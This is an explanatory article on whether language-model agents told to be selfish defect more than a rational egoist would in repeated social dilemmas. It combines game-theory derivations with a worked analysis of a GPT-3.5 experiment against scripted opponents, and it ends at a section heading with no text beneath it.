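# Do language model agents told to be selfish defect more than a rational egoist would?

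## Repeated dilemmas and agents told to be selfish

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions as well as writing text. Researchers have placed such agents in social dilemmas, games where each player gains immediately by acting against the others but all of them lose if everyone does so. In many of these experiments, the researchers tell the agent to be selfish. When a game lasts many rounds, even a player that cares only about its own score often does best by cooperating. The question is whether agents told to be selfish do so, or whether they defect, exploit and hoard so much that their own scores suffer.

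In one game from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), an agent plays ten rounds against a fixed program. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. One of the programs is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Against this program, an agent told to look after itself would earn 14 points by defecting every time (5 points once and 1 point nine times) and 30 by cooperating every time. The highest possible total is 32, from cooperating nine times and defecting in the tenth round, when the program can no longer respond. A purely selfish player that knew it was playing tit-for-tat and knew the length of the game would therefore cooperate in the first nine rounds.

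In this literature, a player cooperates by giving up some payoff to help the group, and defects by taking the action that gives it a higher payoff in the current round. A rational egoist maximises its own total payoff over the whole game and gives no weight, positive or negative, to other players' payoffs. An egoist benchmark is the play, or the payoff, that game theory assigns to a rational egoist in a given game. There are several such benchmarks, and the one used above is the best response to tit-for-tat, which is the strategy that earns a player the most against a tit-for-tat opponent. Over-defection is defecting where a stated egoist benchmark prescribes cooperation, and thereby lowering one's own total payoff.

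By that standard the agent with 14 points over-defects. The same ten defections would be rational against a different partner, so a defection rate means little unless the partner is described. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* also includes programs that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. Because none of them reacts to what the agent does, a rational egoist defects against all three in every round, and earns 50 points against the one that always cooperates.

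### Three games

The ten-round game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its four payoffs have standard names: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The numbers can vary as long as T > R > P > S. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, use the same values as above:

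| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (partner gets 3) | S = 0 (partner gets 5) |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 (partner gets 0) | P = 1 (partner gets 1) |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. In a single round, defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, yet two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2. Many researchers also require 2R to be larger than T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

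The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, each of three players can keep one point or put it into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, including anyone who contributed nothing. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 1.5 points. If one player keeps its point while the others contribute, it ends with 2 and they end with 1 each. If nobody contributes, each ends with 1. A contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it, so in a single round a player always earns more by keeping it.

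Tirapongprasert and colleagues frame their public goods game as an orchard shared by four agents. In each round, an agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste. The harvesters divide the apples among themselves, and a cleaner gets nothing. Waste rises by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners hold it steady. The apple yield starts to fall when waste exceeds 15 units and reaches zero at 100. If there is no waste at the start, four agents that only harvest reduce the yield to zero in thirteen rounds.

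In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock, and whatever one takes is gone for the others. Fisheries, grazing land and aquifers are the usual examples. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) builds such a game around an energy reserve from which four agents draw electricity at night. The reserve regrows by a logistic rule, which is also a standard model of fish stocks, and grows fastest when it is half full.

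For example, suppose four users share a stock of 50 units, with a capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 0.4. The stock grows by 0.4 × 50 × (1 − 50/100) = 10 units in the first round, so each user can take 2.5 units every round and the stock stays at 50. If each takes 5 instead, the stock is almost empty after four rounds, and only about 5 units are left for the four to share in the fifth. Including that last share, each user has taken about 21 units. Users who kept to 2.5 would pass that total in the ninth round and could go on collecting.

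### Why a selfish player might hold back

A rational egoist defects in a prisoner's dilemma that it will play only once. Repetition can give it a reason to cooperate, because its partner can base later moves on earlier ones. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) use the field's usual phrase for this incentive, "the shadow of the future", in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*.

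How much the future counts depends on the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another round follows. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell their agents it is 70%, and Tewolde and colleagues tell theirs it is 80%, so games last 3.3 and 5 rounds on average. Economists often use a discount factor instead, which is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. It has the same role in the mathematics.

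Tit-for-tat punishes a single defection briefly. A player that defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 points, then 0 while the program retaliates, then 3 a round as before. Cooperating in those first two rounds would have earned 6. Grim trigger is harsher because it cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. With the payoffs in the table and a continuation probability of 70%, always cooperating with a grim-trigger partner earns 10 points on average, and always defecting earns about 7.3. If the continuation probability is low enough, defecting earns more.

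A known final round also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Two rational players will both defect in the last round, so neither has any cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters usually avoid this by letting chance decide when the game ends. A tit-for-tat program doesn't reason this way, so cooperating for nine rounds benefits a rational egoist in the ten-round example even though the end is fixed. Having many rounds left gives an egoist no reason to cooperate with a partner that will always defect, so the egoist also needs some reason to expect the partner to respond to its choices.

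Reputation gives agents a reason to cooperate even with strangers. In one set-up that Tewolde and colleagues tested, agents meet a randomly chosen partner each round and can read that partner's record first. An agent that defects can therefore lose the cooperation of later partners who see the defection. An agent cannot tell from a list of past defections alone whether a partner exploits cooperators or punishes exploiters, so Tewolde and colleagues also tried a fuller record that includes the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

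Defectors are harder to punish in a group. In a two-player game, a cooperator can stop cooperating with the one player who defected, but someone who stops contributing to a public good hurts the other contributors as well as the free-rider.

When a shared resource regrows, users have a reason to hold back even if nobody punishes overuse, because part of what they leave grows and is available to them later, though other users also draw on it. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay argued that individually rational users ruin a commons, and Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that prevented this through monitoring and graduated sanctions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rely on a third line of work, dynamic models in which purely selfish users can still preserve the resource if later rounds carry enough weight.

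### Egoism as a philosophical theory

Philosophers discussed the same issue long before game theory existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) separates psychological egoism, the claim that people ultimately aim only at their own welfare, from ethical and rational egoism, which are claims about what a person ought to do. According to rational egoism, a person ought to perform an action if and only if, and because, it maximises that person's self-interest. The timing of a benefit does not matter in itself, so a rational egoist must give up a small gain now for a larger one later, for example by saving for a pension. On the competing present-aim theory, only present desires matter, so someone who does not now want a pension may have no reason to save for one. The entry also describes an argument that egoists should generally act as if other people mattered, because nobody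 accepts promises from a person who breaks them whenever it is convenient. Thomas Hobbes made an early version of this argument in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651). His "Fool" holds that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it brings a benefit. Hobbes answers that nobody survives without allies, and that a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join a society only "by the error of them that receive him", which he cannot sensibly rely on. Hobbes adds that a lucky outcome does not make the breach reasonable. Neither argument supports cooperating with everyone. Hobbes confines his to cases where the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance, and on the encyclopedia's account an egoist has no reason to cooperate with those who can neither cooperate in return nor retaliate.

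### What the agent reads and returns

Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024) describe the basic setup of these experiments in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*. The experimenter sends a language model a text prompt describing the situation, and the model's reply determines what the agent does. In a repeated game, this happens once per round.

The prompt that Tirapongprasert and colleagues wrote is typical. It contains the rules, the four payoffs, the 70% chance of another round, a line describing the agent's character, and a list of both players' earlier moves. It ends with a request to think step by step about the agent's "long-run interest" and then answer with one word, Cooperate or Defect. The games ran for 30 rounds, far longer than a 70% chance would normally produce, so anyone setting a benchmark for these agents has to specify whether it uses the stated odds or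 the real length.

The experiments also differ in other ways that affect what their results can show. Pal and colleagues call the two options L and R, to avoid words that a model might associate with the textbook game, and ask for a single letter with no explanation. Tewolde and colleagues ask for a probability for each action and draw the move at random using those probabilities. The partner may be a fixed program, a different model or a copy of the same model, which is called self-play.

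### Three ways of asking for selfishness

A payoff instruction gives an agent only a goal. Tewolde and colleagues use "Your objective is to maximize your total points", which is close to the definition of a rational egoist.

A selfish role describes a character, such as the "cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success above all else" in Phelps and Russell's *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2024). Phelps and Russell left the payoffs out of their role descriptions so that they could reuse the descriptions in other games. The model therefore has to infer what a cunning strategist would do given the payoffs, and its answer may depend as much on how such characters usually behave in stories as on any calculation. Roles also differ in their instructions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell their self-interested agent to care "more about your own payoff than about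 your opponent's", which leaves room for caring a little about the opponent, and add that it may deceive.

A rivalrous role gives the agent the goal of beating the others. Phelps and Russell used the role of an athlete "driven by the desire to win at any cost", and Pal and colleagues tried the sentence "Try to get more points than the other agent".

In the ten-round game, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat wins 14–9, while one that cooperates nine times and then defects wins 32–27. The margin is 5 points in both cases, so a pure rival, which cares only about the margin, has no reason to prefer the second result, although it is worth more than twice as much to a rational egoist. Steady cooperation ends in a 30–30 draw, which a rival ranks below 14–9. Constant defection is therefore a good strategy for a rival, and a low total score does not show that it has failed. It is a mistake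 only for an agent that aims to maximize its own total. When an agent is given a selfish role, it is less clear whether constant defection is a mistake, because the description of a character does not specify which of the two aims the agent has.

In practice the categories overlap. Phelps and Russell put their roles in a prompt that also gives the goal as earning as much money as possible. Pal and colleagues class "Maximize your own number of points" as a competitive framing, alongside the sentence about getting more points than the other agent. Pal and colleagues tested each sentence in an otherwise identical prompt on five models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o always or almost always defected under both, and Llama 3.3 played grim trigger under both. Only GPT-5 responded differently to the two sentences. It always defected when told to outscore the other agent,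 but still cooperated in some situations when told to maximize its own points.

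## What a rational egoist would do

When Pal and colleagues asked models to maximize their own points, the prompt described an interaction "over several rounds" but didn't give the probability of another round. That isn't enough information to tell whether the models that always defected lost points by doing so. An egoist's best play depends on the payoffs, how likely the game is to continue, and how the partner responds to a defection, and it is easy to calculate for simple games.

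### When cooperation pays

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and the continuation probability is δ. An egoist that always cooperates earns R in the first round, R in the second with probability δ, R in the third with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An egoist that defects at once earns T and then P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the comparison, because as long as both players have cooperated, each new round presents the same choice as the first. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

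R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a player gains in the round when it defects. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount it loses in each later round. The threshold therefore rises with the temptation to defect and falls as the loss in each later round grows.

Tewolde and colleagues used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Against a partner that cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns an average of 2/0.2 = 10 points. One that defects from the start earns 3 + 0.8 × 1/0.2 = 7. Cooperating earns more whenever the continuation probability is above (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and 0.8 is well above that.

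Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) derive the same threshold in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments. They use grim trigger because no other strategy punishes a defection more severely. If the future matters too little to make cooperation worthwhile against grim trigger, no milder strategy can support steady mutual cooperation. Above the threshold, two grim-trigger players are in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by changing its strategy at any point the game might reach. That includes the points after a defection, where each player expects the other to defect forever and so does best by defecting too. A Nash equilibrium is weaker, because it rules out gains only from the start of the game.

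Tit-for-tat is milder than grim trigger, so steady cooperation must also beat alternating between defection and cooperation. A player can defect, cooperate while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then repeat. Over those two rounds it earns T and then S, while a steady cooperator earns R twice. Cooperation is better if R + δR ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this threshold is also 0.5. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, the values that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used, it is 0.67, although the grim-trigger threshold is only 0.5. At their stated 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 10 points on average, alternating earns 9.8, and constant defection earns 7.3. At 60%, the figures would be 7.5, 7.8 and 6.5, so an egoist that knew it faced tit-for-tat would defect in every other round.

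The grim-trigger calculation also applies to the public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. Suppose all three contribute until someone fails to, and nobody contributes after that. Each player earns 1.5 points a round while everyone contributes, 2 in a round when it alone keeps its point, and 1 a round after contributions stop. The threshold continuation probability is (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1), again 0.5. At a continuation probability of 80%, a player earns an expected 7.5 points by contributing throughout and 6 by keeping its point from the start.

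### A known last round

These thresholds assume that another round is always possible. When both players know which round is the last, they expect defection in that round and so have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a repeated donation game, in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. They prove that when the players know the number of rounds, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to defect in every round, even if everyone can see everyone else's record.

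The argument for defecting needs stronger assumptions in earlier rounds. Defecting in the final round is best against any partner, but defecting in the first of ten rounds is best only if the player is confident that the partner is rational, that the partner is equally confident that the player is rational, and so on through every remaining round.

Pal and colleagues tested five models in games of exactly ten rounds, without telling them to be selfish. Four of the models cooperated in every round. In most of these games their partners did too, so the models earned 3 points in the final round when defecting would have earned them 5. They therefore defected slightly too little. GPT-5 defected only in the last round of each game. Backward induction prescribes defecting in all ten rounds, so by that standard it cooperated in nine rounds too many. Against partners that would have retaliated, though,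 it played about as well as an egoist could.

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a rational egoist may cooperate in a game with a known end if it is slightly unsure how its partner will play. For example, an egoist might play a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against a partner it thinks either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. If the egoist plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects, it earns 32 points against tit-for-tat and 9 against a constant defector. Always defecting earns 14 and 10. Compared with always defecting, the cooperative plan gains 18 points or loses 1, so it has the higher expected score whenever the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above 1 in 19.

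A rational partner gains by playing tit-for-tat for as long as the egoist is unsure whether it faces a tit-for-tat player, so two egoists may cooperate until the end is near. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of this doubt, not on the length of the game. A language model that cooperates early in a game of known length may therefore be acting rationally, unless the experimenter has told it that its partner is definitely a rational egoist.

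People also cooperate less when they know which round will be the last. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games that could end at random after any round with games of the same average length whose number of rounds the subjects knew. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) reproduce his results in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. With a 75% chance of another round, subjects cooperated in 37.6% of their choices, against 21.4% when they knew there would be exactly four rounds. With a 50% chance, the rate was 27.4%, against 10.1% for exactly two rounds. In single-round games, it was about 10% whether subjects were told that there was no chance of another round or that there would be exactly one round.

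### The folk theorem

A continuation probability above the threshold makes cooperation a possible outcome between egoists, but not the only one. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can achieve any feasible set of average payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by defecting. Two patient egoists could therefore settle on mutual cooperation at 2 points each, or on taking turns to exploit each other at an average of 1.5. One could even always cooperate while the other defects every third round, because the exploited player still averages 1.33 and would get less if the arrangement broke down.

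Permanent defection by everyone is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are. If the partner will always defect, cooperating in a round earns 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change the partner's later moves. Tewolde and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both point this out for the games they study. At a continuation probability of 80%, two constant defectors earn 5 points each instead of the 10 they could have earned by cooperating, and neither can do better by changing alone.

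A high defection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model defects more than a rational egoist would. Zheng and colleagues ran Dal Bó's design on six language models, with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10. With a 75% chance of another round, Claude 3.5 cooperated in 98.7% of its choices and DeepSeek-R1 in 0.8%. The grim-trigger threshold for these payoffs is a 54% chance of another round, so an egoist could rationally cooperate or defect, depending on what it expected of its partner. When there was no chance of another round, Claude 3.5 cooperated every time. A rational egoist would have defected, because cooperation in a single round earns less whatever the partner does.

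In self-play, where a model plays against a copy of itself, it is less clear who the player is. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, model AI systems that each advise many people and try to maximize their own clients' total payoff. In one example, one system advises 90% of the players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and another advises the rest. Each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. In the only equilibrium, the large system tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large system's clients lose 2.3 on average and the small one's lose 0.4. In experiments on selfish agents, by contrast, the prompt usually refers to the agent's own points. An egoist benchmark for those experiments therefore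 has to treat each copy of a model as a separate player, even though one choice by the model may in effect decide both moves.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Since cooperation and defection can both be equilibria, an egoist has to guess which one its partner will choose. Game theorists often use a criterion called risk dominance for this. In a repeated dilemma, cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger earns more than constant defection against a partner who is equally likely to play either one.

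With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 80%, grim trigger earns 10 against itself and 4 against a constant defector. Constant defection earns 7 against grim trigger and 5 against itself. Against an even mixture of the two, grim trigger averages 7 and defection 6, so cooperation is risk dominant. The two strategies break even when the partner has a 25% chance of playing grim trigger, because choosing grim trigger over defection gains 3 points if the partner plays it too and loses 1 if the partner defects. For these payoffs, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a continuation probability of 0.5 and risk dominant at 0.67. The thresholds differ because the sucker's payoff S matters only to a player who is unsure of the partner.

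Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how far people follow this logic. They had 266 New York University students each play 23 to 77 repeated games for money, with a random partner for each game. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The experimenters varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round. In the table, the required belief is how likely the partner must be to play a cooperative strategy for cooperating to earn more than defecting. The last column is the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game.

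| Chance of another round | Reward | Status of cooperation | Required belief | Students cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | Not an equilibrium | None is enough | 10% |
| 50% | 40 | Equilibrium only | 72% | 19% |
| 50% | 48 | Risk dominant | 38% | 39% |
| 75% | 32 | Equilibrium only | 81% | 26% |
| 75% | 40 | Risk dominant | 27% | 61% |
| 75% | 48 | Risk dominant | 16% | 85% |

Comparing the last two columns shows which choice would have earned an egoist more, assuming that first-round cooperators are roughly the people who play cooperative strategies. In the group with a reward of 32 and a 75% chance of another round, an egoist would have done best by defecting. Cooperation is an equilibrium there, but only a quarter of partners cooperated, and four fifths would have had to for cooperation to be the better choice. With a reward of 40 and the same chance, 61% cooperated and 27%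 would have been enough, so people who always defected earned less than they would have by cooperating. With a reward of 48 and a 50% chance, the two choices were about equally good.

As players gained experience, cooperation fell where it was not an equilibrium, from 29% in the early games to about 6% in the late ones, and rose where it was risk dominant, from 47% to 71%. In the late games, constant defection and tit-for-tat together accounted for about 80% of the play.

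In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pool 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies and find the same pattern. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising the continuation probability from about 10% to 90% raises first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first game. By the fifteenth game, the same change raises it from 20% to 81%. Many subjects defected even where theory favors cooperation. In the seventh game, 56% cooperated in the treatments where cooperation was risk dominant, and 16% in the others.

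These rates are more useful as evidence of how an egoist's partners might play than as a standard for the egoist, because they describe people, who may care about fairness or misjudge the odds. If the experimenter clears a language model's memory between games, the first-game figures are probably a closer comparison than the later ones, although the model's training data may include a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma.

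### Noise, anonymity and group size

A rational egoist benefits from cooperating only if defection has consequences, and those depend on what others can see. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 80%, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point immediately. If the partner notices and stops cooperating, the defector loses an expected 4 points later. The egoist therefore does better by defecting if the partner notices fewer than one defection in four.

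False alarms also weaken the incentive to cooperate. Suppose players rely on a public signal that, with probability x, shows a defection in a round when everyone cooperated. Cooperation then lasts into the next round only if the game continues and the signal is correct, so δ(1 − x) replaces δ in the grim-trigger condition. In the same game, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if false alarms occur in no more than 37.5% of rounds. A more forgiving partner would reduce the damage from false alarms, but also the penalty for real defections. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which people cooperated more as the public signal improved.

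Anonymity is the extreme case, in which nobody who matters to the defector learns of the defection. Zhu and colleagues show that if only the two players involved see a move, and no pair meets twice, universal defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even if the game never ends. Public records make cooperation an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least the cost of helping divided by its benefit. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which cooperation grew with experience among people who kept the same partner, but not among people who changed partners every round. Wolitzky's *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) also stresses who meets whom, what they know about each other, and which punishments are feasible.

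Larger groups raise the threshold as well. In a public goods game with N players and a multiplier m, the grim-trigger threshold is (N − m)/(m(N − 1)). With a multiplier of 1.5, the threshold is 0.33 for two players, 0.5 for three and 0.63 for ten.

Doubt about the other players matters more than the threshold suggests. The three-player public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 share a threshold of 0.5, and at a continuation probability of 80% both require a 25% chance that everyone else will cooperate conditionally. That means one other player in the prisoner's dilemma but two in the public goods game, so if those two choose independently, each must be 50% likely to cooperate. In a group of ten, each of the other nine must be 91% likely to cooperate.

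A single free-rider can remove the other players' incentive to contribute. If one of three players never contributes, the other two get back 1 point each when they both contribute, the same as if they had both kept their points. Continued cooperation would gain them nothing, so an egoist in that position defects. A selfish agent that stops contributing in such a group is therefore not defecting more than a rational egoist would.

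### What a rival maximizes

A rivalrous role changes an agent's payoffs. Suppose the agent's utility is its own points minus a fraction α of its partner's points. A rational egoist has α = 0, and a pure rival has α = 1. With these utilities and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the grim-trigger threshold is (1 + 2α)/(2 + α).

The threshold is 0.5 for the egoist and rises to 0.8 when α is one half, meaning that the agent minds its partner's gain half as much as it enjoys its own. Such an agent is therefore exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting in Tewolde and colleagues' game, and a slightly more competitive agent should defect. For a pure rival the threshold is 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave it level with its partner, so it loses nothing if cooperation breaks down, and constant defection is rational however long the game may last.

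Pal and colleagues draw a related distinction between rival and partner strategies. A rival never earns less than its opponent, and a partner is a Nash equilibrium that cooperates fully with a copy of itself. Constant defection is both a rival strategy and a Nash equilibrium, so an agent that adopts it after being told to outscore its opponent has made no strategic mistake.

The way experimenters pay people raises a similar problem. In the earliest experiment with random endings, from 1978, Roth and Murnighan gave a prize to the "best player", whereas later experimenters paid by the point. Their subjects cooperated in 19% of first rounds at the lowest continuation probability and 36% at the highest. Using later data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the rates would be 49% and 62% for people playing their first game with the same payoffs. They suggest the prize may explain part of the gap,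 but Roth and Murnighan's subjects also played against programmed opponents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prize.

### Four benchmarks and a measure of over-defection

Experimenters can hold a selfish agent to four different standards, which require different information and support different conclusions.

| Benchmark | Information required | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
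| Best response to a known opponent | The opponent's exact strategy | Which defections were mistakes, and their cost |
| Whether cooperation is an equilibrium | Payoffs, continuation probability, what players can observe | Whether egoists could sustain cooperation at all |
| Equilibrium selection | The same, plus beliefs about partners or data on human play | Whether cooperation was a reasonable bet |
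| Payoff forgone | Results of other strategies against the same partners | Whether a more cooperative strategy would have earned more |

The equilibrium test is most informative when cooperation fails it. An agent that refuses steady mutual cooperation has made no error if the continuation probability is below the threshold, but it may also be right to defect when the probability is above it. Risk dominance reduces this uncertainty, but defecting where cooperation is risk dominant is a poor bet only if the agent's partners were in fact likely enough to cooperate.

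Best response to a known opponent allows a verdict on each move. At any point in the game, let V(C) be the most the agent can expect to earn from then on if it cooperates now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Let V(D) be the same quantity if it defects now. Over-defection is a defection made when V(C) is larger than V(D), and the rate is

over-defection rate = (defections when V(C) > V(D)) / (rounds in which V(C) > V(D)).

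An agent that defects when the value of cooperating, V(C), is larger than the value of defecting, V(D), loses V(C) − V(D). The opposite error is to cooperate when V(D) is larger, and we can measure it by counting those moves.

In the ten-round game against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better in each of the first nine rounds, whatever the agent has done before. An agent that always defects therefore has an over-defection rate of 100%, even though its tenth defection is correct. It loses 1 point by defecting in the first round, 2 points in each of rounds two to eight, and 3 points in round nine. In total it scores 14, which is 18 points below the best possible score of 32. It loses 17 of those points by failing to return to cooperation after the first defection. Against programs that don't react to the agent's moves, constant defection is not over-defection.

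This measure assumes that the agent knows its opponent's strategy. An agent that has to discover the strategy may have good reason to defect early, for example to test whether the opponent retaliates. If the prompt doesn't describe the opponent, late defections that follow several rounds of visible retaliation are better evidence of a mistake than a defection on the opening move.

When the partners are other language models, the experimenter usually doesn't know their strategies and can't calculate V(C) and V(D). Payoff forgone is then the practical measure. The experimenter runs a set of alternative strategies against the same partners and calculates

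payoff forgone = (average total of the best alternative) − (average total of the agent).

A positive result counts as over-defection only if the best alternative also cooperates more often than the agent, because an agent can lose points in other ways, such as by cooperating with a partner that always defects. The result is also a lower bound, since an untested strategy might have earned more.

What a rational egoist would do depends heavily on its partners. Suppose the continuation probability is 80%, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and half the partners play grim trigger while the other half always defect. A constant defector then averages 6 points and a grim-trigger player 7, so the defector forgoes 1 point. If only one partner in five plays grim trigger, constant defection averages 5.4 points and grim trigger 5.2, so the defector forgoes nothing. A constant defector also forgoes nothing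 when it plays a copy of itself, although both copies earn half of what they would have earned by both cooperating.

The experimenter has to play the alternatives in new games. Changing the agent's moves in the record of an old game would leave the partner's moves fixed, and defection always earns more against fixed moves.

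## Selfish roles against scripted opponents

When an opponent follows a fixed rule, the experimenter knows how it will respond to any sequence of moves and can calculate the best response exactly. Every agent also faces the same opponent, so a difference between two agents can't come from one having had a more cooperative partner. Phelps and Russell used this design in an early test of selfish roles, on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment is simple enough to work through in full, and it shows how an average cooperation rate can be misleading.

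### Fifteen roles and four programs

Phelps and Russell wrote 15 one-sentence roles in five groups of three. The selfish roles are a cunning strategist, a "shrewd businessperson" and a "calculating politician". The competitive roles are a ruthless equities trader, an athlete who wants to win at any cost, and an entrepreneur who tries to outperform rivals. The cooperative roles include a diplomatic negotiator, and the altruistic roles include a selfless philanthropist. In the control group, the prompt calls the model a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or gives it no role at all.

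The prompt that Phelps and Russell published assigns the role, then describes an investment game with "another person" who is waiting in the next room. In each of six announced rounds, each player chooses one of two projects. They earn $5 each if both cooperate and $3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $7 and the cooperator gets nothing. The control group is also told to earn as much money as possible, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a selfish role to that instruction.

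The partner is really one of four programs. One always defects and one always cooperates. The other two play tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection.

Language models can react to details that have nothing to do with the game, such as capital letters or the order of the options. Phelps and Russell varied these details at random to make 30 versions of each role, which gave them 450 simulated participants. Each participant played every program three times on each of the three models at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 32,400 games. Phelps and Russell excluded about a tenth of the games because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer.

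They also ran a dictator game, in which the agent decides once how much of a sum to give to a partner who has no say. A rational egoist gives nothing, because giving earns it nothing in return.

| Group | Mean cooperation in the six-round dilemma | Mean share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
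| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

In the dictator game, the selfish roles came close to rational egoism. In the repeated dilemma, they cooperated in 41% of rounds, and a rational egoist would also move toward cooperation when a partner can respond. The two games also differ in payoffs and wording, so repetition may not explain the whole difference. Whether a rational egoist would cooperate more or less than 41% of the time depends on how the four programs play.

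### The best score against each program

A rational egoist defects in all six rounds against either program, because neither reacts to the agent and defecting earns more each round. Against the program that always defects, defecting earns 3 a round and cooperating earns nothing, so the best total is 18. Against the one that always cooperates, defecting earns 7 a round instead of 5, so the best total is 42.

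Against a tit-for-tat opponent that opens with cooperation, however, an agent that cooperates five times and defects in the last round earns 5 × 5 + 7 = 32, while one that always defects earns 7 + 5 × 3 = 22. Cooperation is the better move in each of the first five rounds even if the agent has already defected. For example, an agent facing retaliation in the fifth round earns 0 + 7 = 7 by cooperating and then defecting, but 3 + 3 = 6 by defecting twice.

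If tit-for-tat opens with defection, the agent has to give up points in the first round to establish cooperation. It earns nothing for cooperating in that round, 5 in each of the next four, and 7 for defecting in the last, for a total of 27. Constant defection earns 18 because tit-for-tat never has a cooperative move to copy.

| Program | Always defect | Always cooperate | Best response | Cooperative rounds in the best response |
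|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | 18 | 25 | 27 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | 22 | 30 | 32 | 5 |
| Always cooperates | 42 | 30 | 42 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 21.25 | 29.75 | 2.5 |

An agent that played the best response to each program would cooperate in an average of 2.5 of the six rounds, or 42%. The selfish roles cooperated in 41% of rounds, so on this comparison GPT-3.5 looks almost perfectly egoistic.

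The comparison is uninformative without the breakdown by partner, because agents with the same cooperation rate can earn different scores. An agent could reach a 42% cooperation rate by cooperating in five rounds out of six with the two tit-for-tat programs and never with the other two, and it would earn 29.75 points on average. An agent that cooperated at random 42% of the time with every partner would earn about 22.8, which is less than an agent that defects in every round.

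### How the selfish roles played

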